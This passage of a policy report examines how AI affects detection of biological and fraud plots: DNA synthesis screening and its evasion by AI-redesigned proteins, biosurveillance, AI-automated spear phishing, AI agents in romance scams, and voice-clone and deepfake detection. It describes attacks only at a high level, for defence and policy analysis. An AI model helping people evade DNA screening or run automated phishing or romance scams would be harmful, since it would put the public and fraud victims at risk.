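Laboratory trials have had trouble keeping up with new models. METR (2026), a research organisation with a staff member among the novice trial's senior authors, notes that companies launched four leading models during the trial, and proposes two such trials a year. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the mid-2025 result when it calls the laboratory evidence mixed, but it also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. This is a clear advance on the models in the trial, which frequently gave participants wrong answers on one of the core tasks, though it does not show that a novice could follow the guidance.

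### Whether a plotter with fewer helpers is harder to catch

CSIS expects AI to reduce the number of experts needed for a biological weapon. It quotes a 2025 paper by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who argue that individuals could gain abilities that once required specialised knowledge and resources. On this view, someone who can get advice from AI at any hour needs neither a team nor long training.

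The evidence for this claim comes mostly from tests of knowledge and planning, where AI does best. If the claim is right, the authorities lose potential informants, though it is unclear how much that matters. No teacher or recruited specialist raised the alarm in time in any of the three historical cases. The need for tacit knowledge may have protected the public mainly by making plots fail, and only sometimes by exposing them.

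Alexe argues instead that AI hides early learning and planning but leaves the physical constraints in place. OpenAI likewise says that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. The novice trial supports this position as far as success is concerned. Even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks, 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks. A real plotter would also have to find the space, buy the equipment and explain both if asked.

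Hands-on work gives other people a chance to detect a plot, but the historical cases suggest that they often miss it. Aum's laboratory work took years and produced a stench that brought officials to the site, but they did not discover what the group was doing. If Ivins was the sender, he went unnoticed before the attack even though he worked in a government building that kept electronic records of his movements.

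A recent plot in India shows that a plotter who uses AI can still have many contacts with other people. Alexe summarises an assessment by Indago Technologies of a doctor in Hyderabad who allegedly turned his apartment into a makeshift laboratory to produce the toxin ricin for a branch of Islamic State. He used search engines and at least one chatbot to look into materials and suppliers. Police in Gujarat broke up the plot in November 2025, before he had isolated the toxin. The chatbot may have spared him from asking people questions that would have raised suspicion. But he still had two younger accomplices and a handler who directed him, and the group was also smuggling weapons across the border and scouting targets. Any of these activities could have exposed him, even if nobody had seen his searches.

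A lone plotter with scientific training and no need for weapons or a handler would leave fewer chances for detection. Detection would then depend on landlords, equipment sellers, neighbours and laboratory safety staff, who see the physical work. Nearly everything they see is legitimate science, so they face the same problem of false alarms as a shop selling chemical precursors. Suppliers of pathogens are better placed, because there are few of them and the law requires them to check their customers. The rules that followed Harris's order closed the gap he had used, but they cover existing organisms. The horsepox researchers began with pieces of DNA made to order, and catching a plotter who did the same would depend on the DNA supplier checking the order.

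## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone who starts from a digital design, as the horsepox researchers did, has to order the DNA or make it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, calls the order the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". AI can help someone design and plan in private, but it can't supply the DNA, so the order may be the first step that another person sees.

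*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that campaigns for mandatory screening, makes the fullest case for treating DNA orders as a chokepoint. The institute compared them with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none of those as promising. Almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, while many other supplies matter only for particular viruses. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well. Roughly 200 firms sell it, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and about a ninth in the European Union.

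A DNA order is also less ambiguous than a purchase of chemical precursors because it includes the sequence, which can show whether the customer wants part of a smallpox virus or a gene that makes cells glow.

However, the argument applies more to future plots than to past ones. Aum Shinrikyo, Harris and the sender of the anthrax letters all used or sought existing organisms, and IFP knows of no case in which anyone built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

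### What happens to an order

Synthesis screening means checking orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before delivery. Firms differ in the details, but a full check has six steps:

1. The customer submits a sequence, with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", which come mainly from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It usually compares both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes.
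3. The firm checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether the stated purpose is plausible.
4. If the software or the customer check raises a concern, a trained person reviews the order and may ask the customer questions.
5. The firm delivers the DNA or refuses the order, and it may report the customer to the authorities.
6. The firm keeps a record of the order and of its decision.

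DNA suppliers have to judge the sequence and the customer together. A vaccine laboratory has good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match to that virus is weak evidence of harmful intent until the supplier checks who placed the order. Customer checks can also miss an attacker with legitimate credentials. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, the most damaging biological attacker in recent American history was an army scientist with excellent credentials.

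The screening software works well on ordinary orders. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the developers of several tools a set of test sequences without revealing which ones were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97% of the whole set correctly. When a single tool disagreed with the rest, the cause was often a different definition of "dangerous". NIST built the set to test baseline performance under current recommendations, so the result doesn't show how well the tools detect redesigned sequences.

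### The test with AI-redesigned proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Different chains can fold into similar shapes. AI design tools, which chemists use to develop medicines and enzymes, can propose a new chain for an existing shape. Screening software that looks for familiar sequences may not recognise the new chain.

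Researchers at Microsoft tested this with partners from the DNA industry in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025). They used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern and ran the new sequences through four screening tools. The software produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The tools could not detect them reliably, and thousands passed.

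The team then worked with the tools' developers on a software fix. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, the trade site GlobalSpec reported. That figure doesn't cover all 75,000 variants, because Wittmann and colleagues concentrated on those more likely to work like the original protein and so to be dangerous.

The team ran the whole test on computers, so it could not determine which variants would work. Software predicted their shapes, but a protein with the right predicted shape may still fail to fold, fall apart or do nothing. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that laboratory tests have confirmed the function of only some redesigned proteins. The 3% that passed may include many variants that do not work and are therefore harmless. Some variants that the team considered unlikely to work might also turn out to work.

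A redesigned protein is much simpler than a redesigned virus, which needs many parts that work together. In September 2025, scientists published the first working genomes written entirely by AI, for a virus that infects only bacteria. According to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats, these genomes were similar enough to natural ones for existing screening to recognise them.

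The contest between screening and evasion continued after the fix. Much of the same team published a sequel in July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues). Some supporters of screening have also become more cautious. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has made DNA screening a priority. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), they warn that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches, and they accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped.

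### Comparing sequences or predicting what they do

Nearly all screening software today looks for the closest known relative of an ordered sequence and flags the order if that relative is on the list. This is fast and cheap, and a reviewer can see which organism triggered the flag and judge whether the flag makes sense.

The screening list's weakness is that it mostly classifies sequences by the organism they come from. Dangerous organisms have many harmless genes, so the software flags orders that pose no risk. It can also miss a harmful sequence that isn't closely similar to any on the list, as *Beyond sequence similarity* explains.

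The alternative is to predict what a sequence would do, regardless of what it resembles. In principle, this could clear the harmless genes of a dangerous organism and catch a new toxin unlike any known one. But a model needs examples to learn from, and scientists have tested few harmful proteins thoroughly. A large collection of such results would itself be dangerous to publish. What a protein does can also depend on where it ends up, so the sequence alone may not be enough to predict its effects. A reviewer would find a prediction harder to check than a match with a named virus, and an unreliable model could add to the false alarms. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, called predicting the danger of future synthetic proteins a significant challenge.

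Firms can combine the two methods, using comparison for most orders and prediction for sequences that don't resemble any known ones. Customer checks give some protection when both methods fail, because a firm can find out that a customer's laboratory doesn't exist without knowing what the ordered DNA does.

### Firms and machines outside the checks

In 2009 several leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and customers. By 2025 it had 40 members in 10 countries (Diggans, 2025, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*). In 2017 the consortium estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 known providers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and outsiders can identify screening at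 only a small fraction of them.

The figures are compatible because the largest firms produce most of the DNA. But a plotter needs only one firm, even a small one, to take the order, so the share of firms that screen matters more than the share of DNA those firms make.

Tests suggest that such firms exist. IFP's researchers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody questioned them. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that in other tests, several American companies sent fragments of tightly regulated viruses to home addresses without any checks. A fragment can't infect anyone, so these tests measure how careful the firms are, not how easily someone could build a virus.

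#### How much coverage is enough

IFP wants more than 80% of firms to screen orders by 2030, and 90% of firms to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a rough illustration, if these targets are treated as probabilities, a plotter who picks a firm at random has a 28% chance of receiving the DNA. If firms only refuse suspicious orders, he can try elsewhere, and his chance of success rises to 63% over three attempts. If the first firm to flag his order also reports him and the police act quickly, his chance stays close to 28%.

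IFP's own model also includes plotters who are deterred before ordering and others who look for careless firms. In the model, screening has almost no benefit when few firms do it, but the benefit rises rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. These results depend on how easily plotters give up, which nobody has measured.

IFP compares the deterrent effect of DNA screening to that of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had LoJack, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. The comparison probably overstates how well screening deters attackers, because a professional thief steals many cars and will sooner or later pick a protected one, while someone planning an attack may place only a few orders.

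The effect also depends on uncertainty about which firms screen, so IFP opposes publishing lists of those that do. The new American policy provides for a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Researchers need this list to follow the rules. A firm that isn't on it may still screen, which preserves some uncertainty.

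#### Shared records

Orders spread over several firms are harder to assess because each firm sees only part of what the customer is buying. The proposed solution is for firms to keep records that can be compared across the industry. The records from before the Palm Springs bombing were similarly scattered.

Customers' sequences are often trade secrets, so proposals call for methods that reveal a suspicious combination without exposing everyone's orders. A system that compares orders as they arrive can stop a delivery, but if investigators open the records only after an attack, they may find the culprit without having had any warning.

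#### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site, have existed since the 1980s, but newer ones make longer pieces and avoid some of the hazardous chemicals. If their owners no longer need to order DNA, no outside firm has the chance to check the sequence. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* found in 2025 that export controls were the only rules that applied consistently to these machines, and they don't cover domestic sales.

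The obvious remedy is to build the check into the DNA synthesizer, which would send each sequence to a screening service and run only after approval. The manufacturer can also check the buyer, but the machine may later pass to someone else. Monrad and colleagues consider secure machines necessary for their plan and know of nobody working on the problem full-time.

### The law in December 2026

American policy has developed in reaction to events, starting with the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. The health department published voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from firms that declared that they screened orders.

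Those requirements were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline. In the meantime, some organisations followed the 2024 version while others waited.

The replacement for the 2024 framework came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must send orders above a minimum length through a screening service that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the services with simulated attacks, whereas the 2024 framework relied on firms' own declarations.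 New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified service has authorised, apart from limited offline use.

Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future administration can change it.

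*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises what several specialists told *Science* about the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that firms would now screen all their customers, including those without federal grants. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that many benchtop machines are already in use, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back.

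Congress could close the largest gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741), introduced by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would apply to everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules on screening orders, checking customers and detecting orders split between firms. Auditors would test whether the checks work, and a firm that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $750,000. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026 and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. NTI wants a combined version passed early in the next Congress.

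Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In an open letter of June 2026, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, technology executives and former officials asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories called the evidence on present-day AI risk "genuinely mixed" and argued that screening makes sense however one interprets it. Some of them also have something to gain. AI companies may prefer rules that apply to another industry, and DNA companies that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost.

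| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued; takes full effect in October 2027 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers |
| S.3741 and H.R. 10197 | Not passed | Under S.3741, all sellers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed by the European Commission, with screening rules | Nobody until it becomes law |
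| UK screening guidance | Voluntary; the government has named mandatory screening a priority | Nobody |
| New Zealand bill | Introduced | Nobody until it becomes law |

National rules can influence firms abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects access to the American market to spread screening more than diplomacy would. Firms that sell only to local or private customers lack this incentive.

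### Cost, false alarms and the burden on research

Small firms with thin margins worry most about the cost of screening. Software for checking sequences is no longer the main expense, since free tools exist. Checking customers costs more, because somebody has to look up their publications and employers and search sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of these checks from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's.

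A British analysis that IFP also cites found that mandatory screening would return £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies annual costs of about £60 million. Such a ratio depends heavily on how likely pandemics from synthetic DNA are and how many of them screening would prevent. No such pandemic has ever occurred, so someone who thinks the risk is much smaller than the analysis assumes could reasonably conclude that screening would cost more than it is worth.

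As with chemical precursors, most alarms will be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that one order in 100,000 comes from a plotter, and that the software flags 95% of dangerous orders and 2% of harmless ones. Reviewers would examine about 2,000 harmless orders, on average, for each plotter they found. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* names the cost of such reviews as a flaw of current screening.

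But a false alarm here usually does less harm than one in a police investigation. A biologist at the firm can settle many of them by checking the customer's institution or sending an email, and an innocent customer's order is only slightly delayed. The new American policy could change this, since verified services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. If they reported all 2,000 before anyone had checked the customers, investigators would face a flood of false leads, as in Kaplan's model. Whether that happens depends largely on reporting procedures that NIST has not yet written.

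Esvelt also expects the rules to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers, who may become overcautious because their whole institution's funding is at risk. Large firms could shape the rules to suit themselves, and Hopkins lists this regulatory capture among the policy's challenges. Precise paperwork requirements might keep small competitors out without catching any more plotters.

The objection about evasion is harder to answer, because a skilled and patient plotter may find a way around any check, perhaps with AI's help. But the people AI makes newly dangerous mostly lack skill, and they are more likely to make a mistake in an order. IFP also argues that plotters don't need clever disguises while many firms don't screen at all, so it would get more firms to screen before perfecting the software.

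### How the DNA order measures up as a chokepoint

The main advantage of a DNA order as a preparatory trace is the time it leaves to act. The firm keeps the product until it decides to ship it, so a reviewer who needs three more days can take them. In most of the cases described earlier, by contrast, investigators had to find the plotter before he attacked.

Screening DNA orders also involves relatively few companies. Two hundred gene suppliers, or even 700 providers of all kinds, are far fewer than the shops that sell chemical precursors, and staff at these companies understand the product. False alarms also seem manageable, as long as firms resolve most of them before involving the police.

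The duty to act is weaker, because most firms worldwide can still fill a suspicious order without breaking any screening law. From October 2027, American suppliers will have to screen orders if they want to sell to customers with federal grants, but a firm can avoid this requirement by giving up those customers.

Only some biological plots require an order for synthetic DNA. Someone rebuilding a virus from its sequence needs synthetic DNA, but could make it on an unscreened benchtop machine instead of ordering it. Someone who steals a sample or grows an organism from nature doesn't need it. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Screening orders is therefore a good way to stop one type of biological plot, which AI may make more common, but it doesn't hinder some other types.

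### Detection after release

If nobody notices the preparation, the next chance to detect a biological attack comes when people fall ill, or shortly before. Biosurveillance is the routine search for signs of disease in a population. One method is to test sewage, because infected people shed viruses into it, often before they see a doctor, and a few samples can cover a whole city. Biosurveillance can't prevent an attack, but it can give health authorities more time to limit the harm.

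The best evidence comes from natural outbreaks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers in San Diego sequenced virus from wastewater and found new variants up to 14 days before patient tests did. If infections double every three and a half days, responding two weeks earlier means responding when there are a sixteenth as many. In 2022 laboratories in London found poliovirus in sewage, the authorities offered young children extra vaccine doses, and nobody there developed paralysis.

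In New York State the same year, laboratories tested sewage for polio only after doctors had diagnosed it in a man with paralysis. Using stored samples collected to look for Covid-19, they found that the virus had been circulating for weeks. Most wastewater tests look for a few chosen pathogens, so they can miss others, as screening against a list can. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could in principle find an unfamiliar virus. But the virus would make up a tiny part of the sample, so laboratories would have to sequence a great deal of sewage to find it while infections are still rare.

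False alarms have been a problem for earlier systems. After the anthrax letters, the United States installed air samplers in major cities under the BioWatch programme. By 2014 they had produced roughly 150 alarms, none of them from an attack. Wastewater monitoring has the advantage of being useful even if no attack ever comes, because it also tracks influenza, polio and Covid-19.

Early warning helps most against a disease that spreads from person to person. With anthrax or a toxin, the victims are exposed at the release, so sewage tests may come too late for them. A warning also does little good without tests, treatments and people ready to act on it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses Covid-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring, and gives detection, response and recovery as much attention as prevention. Gronvall likewise wants more money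 for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics.

Testing sewage can't show who released a pathogen, but if the pathogen came from synthetic DNA, investigators could compare its sequence with suppliers' records and perhaps find the order. The open letter gives this as a reason for keeping records even of orders that looked harmless. Its signatories also expect some plotters to be deterred if they know they can be traced.

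## Fraud, from the first message to the payment

Fraud victims read the messages, answer the calls and often send the money themselves, so they see more of a fraud than any bank or police officer does. Advice on avoiding fraud therefore tells people what to look for, such as bad spelling, a greeting without a name or a voice that sounds wrong. AI weakens most of these signs, but it has less effect on the payment because the money usually has to leave through a bank or another firm that can stop it.

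### Finding victims and writing to them

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a link, giving away a password or paying. Fraudsters used to choose between sending one crude message to millions of people and writing a few careful ones. Email providers can learn to recognise a mass-sent text, and recipients notice that the sender knows nothing about them. Spear phishing, which uses personal details, avoids both problems, but somebody has to research each target.

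Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured how much of this work AI can do. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email, chosen at random, and counted how many people clicked the link.

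| Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

For the AI emails, a language model searched the web for each person's projects, interests and colleagues. It found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four targets, which took about 34 minutes per target, while the AI did it for about four cents.

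The cost of the AI emails matters more than their tie with the experts' email, because it shows that fraudsters no longer have to save personal research for a few valuable targets. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person, so the experiment can't show who writes better with the same information.

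Other comparisons are less clear. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, includes a finding that emails written by people worked better. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people ranked text messages tailored to them and marked the point above which they would click. They ranked GPT-4's messages above that point 28% of the time and student-written messages 21% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2024 experiments used weaker models than those available now, so they may understate what fraudsters can currently do.

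Personal details can also give a fraud away. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which tests emails with four levels of workplace detail, points out that a message has to avoid details that look wrong or unusual to the recipient. An email that mentions a colleague who left last year may be easier to spot than one with no names in it. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the most common reason for suspicion was the sender's address, which better writing doesn't change.

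Crude writing in fraudulent emails may sometimes have been deliberate. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that implausible emails saved fraudsters work, because sceptical people ignored them and only the most trusting replied. Fraudsters who had to answer every reply themselves didn't want to spend hours on people who would never pay. If AI answers the replies, fraudsters have less reason to put off sceptics, and more people will have to rely on something other than the wording to recognise fraud.

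AI can also check emails for the people who receive them. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to judge how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97% of the 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But with only 18 legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. People who receive dozens of emails a day would soon ignore a filter with that many false alarms.

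### Weeks of conversation

Romance-baiting scams take longer than phishing. A stranger befriends or courts the victim for weeks or months, then recommends a cryptocurrency investment on a website the fraudsters control. Victims see false profits, pay in more and find they can't withdraw their money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, mostly people whom criminal syndicates had trafficked into compounds in Southeast Asia and forced to write the messages.

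In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust, and senior staff then took over to get the money. This workforce is one of the trade's most visible traces, because it needs offices, dormitories and supplies, and people who escape can describe what they saw. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites. Because the conversations take so much labour, operators soon drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to reply, which protects some potential victims.

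To find out whether AI could do the trust-building, the researchers had 22 volunteers text two strangers for a week, supposedly for a study of how people form relationships online. One stranger was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 installed it when the AI asked, and four when the human did. The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

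The human partners were beginners, while compound staff may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing an app during a university study is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, most of the volunteers clearly didn't detect the AI in a week of conversation. In another study, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

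Scam compounds already use AI, mainly to help their workers. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about it from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, typically to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. No insider reported a scam run entirely by AI. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI, and that bosses wanted experienced people to handle the final payment. The price of AI at a given level of ability has since fallen, so labour's cost advantage may not last.

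If AI takes over the conversations, police will have fewer buildings to raid and fewer escaped workers to interview, and operators will have less reason to drop unpromising victims. But operators won't have to shorten the courtship, since AI can hold many conversations at once. The victim's relatives may still have weeks to notice a new friend whom nobody has met, and the victim's bank may see several payments before the largest one. Social media companies have less chance to notice the scam, because scammers move promising victims to encrypted apps early on.

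### Voices, faces and identity documents

A cloned voice or face can remove a victim's doubts. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected that a message about a secret transaction was phishing. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and paid out about $25 million.

In the largest test of whether people can tell real voices from fake ones, 1,768 people judged genuine recordings and fakes from 138 speech systems in an online game. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports that players recognised 71% of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar game in 2021, but only 61% of those from commercial services, which are easy for anyone to use. They accepted 64% of genuine recordings as real, down from 73% in the earlier game. Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust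 real speech more, though some of the genuine recordings came from newer collections, which may also have made them harder to judge.

Other tests give a wide range of results. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) finds that many studies put people's accuracy between 60% and 80%. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether listeners could tell a clone from the person it imitated, which is closer to a family emergency scam, where the caller pretends to be a relative. Listeners thought the two voices were the same person about 80% of the time. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used the openings of scam calls. Their 22 participants judged only 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing, partly because they took most of the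 human recordings for AI. The human speakers were reading a script with written-in pauses and "ums", which may have made them sound false.

Participants in these tests knew that some of the voices were fake. A parent who gets a call from what sounds like their frightened child isn't thinking about that possibility, so detection in real life is probably worse. Even the accuracy measured by Müller and Choong would be of little use on an ordinary telephone. If one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice, people who judged every call as the players did would catch about 70% of the clones, but they would also distrust about 360 genuine callers in every 1,000 calls. Hanging up and calling the relative back on a known number works much better, because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds.

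Synthetic faces are at least as hard to detect. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often judge them to be more realistic than real ones. In its experiments, people with exceptional face recognition did better than a control group, so firms could perhaps employ them to check doubtful cases. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that people did not judge cloned voices to be more realistic than real ones. Knowing the person may not help people recognize a fake photograph, judging by the title of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

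Banks face a similar problem when somebody opens an account online with a picture of an identity document and a short video. On 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury agency that receives suspicious-activity reports, issued an alert about deepfakes after seeing an increase over the previous two years in reports of their suspected use. Banks often discovered false documents when they reviewed a customer's account-opening papers again, after the account was already open, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues alert on identifying deepfakes targeting financial institutions* (2024).

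The alert also directs banks to signs that remain even when the image is more convincing, such as a device or location that doesn't fit the documents, or money that passes quickly through a new account. More reports don't necessarily mean more forgeries, since banks may have learned to look for them. Later warnings cover more than documents. In May 2025 the FBI warned of AI-generated voice messages imitating senior American officials, and in September 2026 FinCEN issued an alert on overseas scam centres.

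### How much of the loss comes from AI

Americans reported losing almost $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, the FBI's latest annual figure. The FBI also counted complaints related to AI for the first time and recorded 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

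Total losses rose by 26% from 2024, or roughly $4.3 billion. Even if every AI-related loss was new and would not have happened without AI, AI would account for only about a fifth of the increase. There is no 2024 figure for AI-related losses to compare with. Total losses were also growing quickly before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. They rose by about half that year.

However, the FBI thinks its AI figure may be too low. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI could link AI to only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. Victims can report AI only if they recognise it, which is harder when the fake is good. If most scam compounds use ChatGPT daily, as the insiders' accounts suggest, AI plays some part in many more cases than victims mention. But a complaint may also refer to AI because the fraudster advertised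 an "AI trading" scheme, or because the victim guessed. The figures also can't show how much money people would have lost without AI, since a compound that uses AI to translate its messages might have deceived the same victim with a human translator.

### Suspicious-activity reports

In the United States, banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Few are known to lead to action. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry body, surveyed 19 banks about their reporting for 2017. Their software had produced about 16 million alerts, from which staff wrote more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. Europol estimated in 2017 that authorities in the European Union investigated only about a tenth of reports further.

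The 4% is probably too low as a measure of usefulness, because it counts only cases in which investigators contacted the bank, and they can search the database without doing so. The Bank Policy Institute also represents banks, which would like to write fewer reports. The US tax authority's criminal investigators say that more than 80% of the cases they recommend for prosecution involve somebody a bank or other firm had reported. But a report can help with a case that was already open, so neither figure shows how many crimes the authorities would have missed without the reports.

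The reports are more useful when analysed together. FinCEN analysed about two years of reports of suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, starting in 2023, and found approximately $12.7 billion of suspicious activity, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026). Such an analysis can show which methods and routes are common, even when nobody investigates most of the payments.

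But the reporting system is too slow to stop a fraud. An American bank usually has 30 days to file a report after it notices suspicious activity, while a transfer can reach its destination in seconds. In terms of time-based security, the reaction takes far longer than the protection lasts. A bank can refuse a payment without waiting for the authorities, so that decision matters more to the victim than the later report.

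### The banks behind the spam trade

The best evidence that payments are a chokepoint comes from a study of email spam. In 2010 most efforts against spam went into filtering messages and closing websites. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, instead followed the whole business, from the email to the delivery of the goods. They studied spam that advertised medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software.

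Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months. Their software visited the sites and grouped them by the "affiliate programme" behind them, a business that supplies the website, the goods and the payment system and pays spammers a commission. They then placed more than 100 orders. They could see which bank received the money for 76 of these orders, and only 13 banks were involved. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the collected spam.

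The researchers also compared how easily spammers could replace each thing they needed:

| What the spammer needs | How concentrated it was | How easily the spammer can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised addresses | Very easily, often for less than $1 |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Easily, from thousands of providers |
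| Bank account that accepts cards | Three banks served over 95% of the trade | After days or weeks of checks, with high fees |

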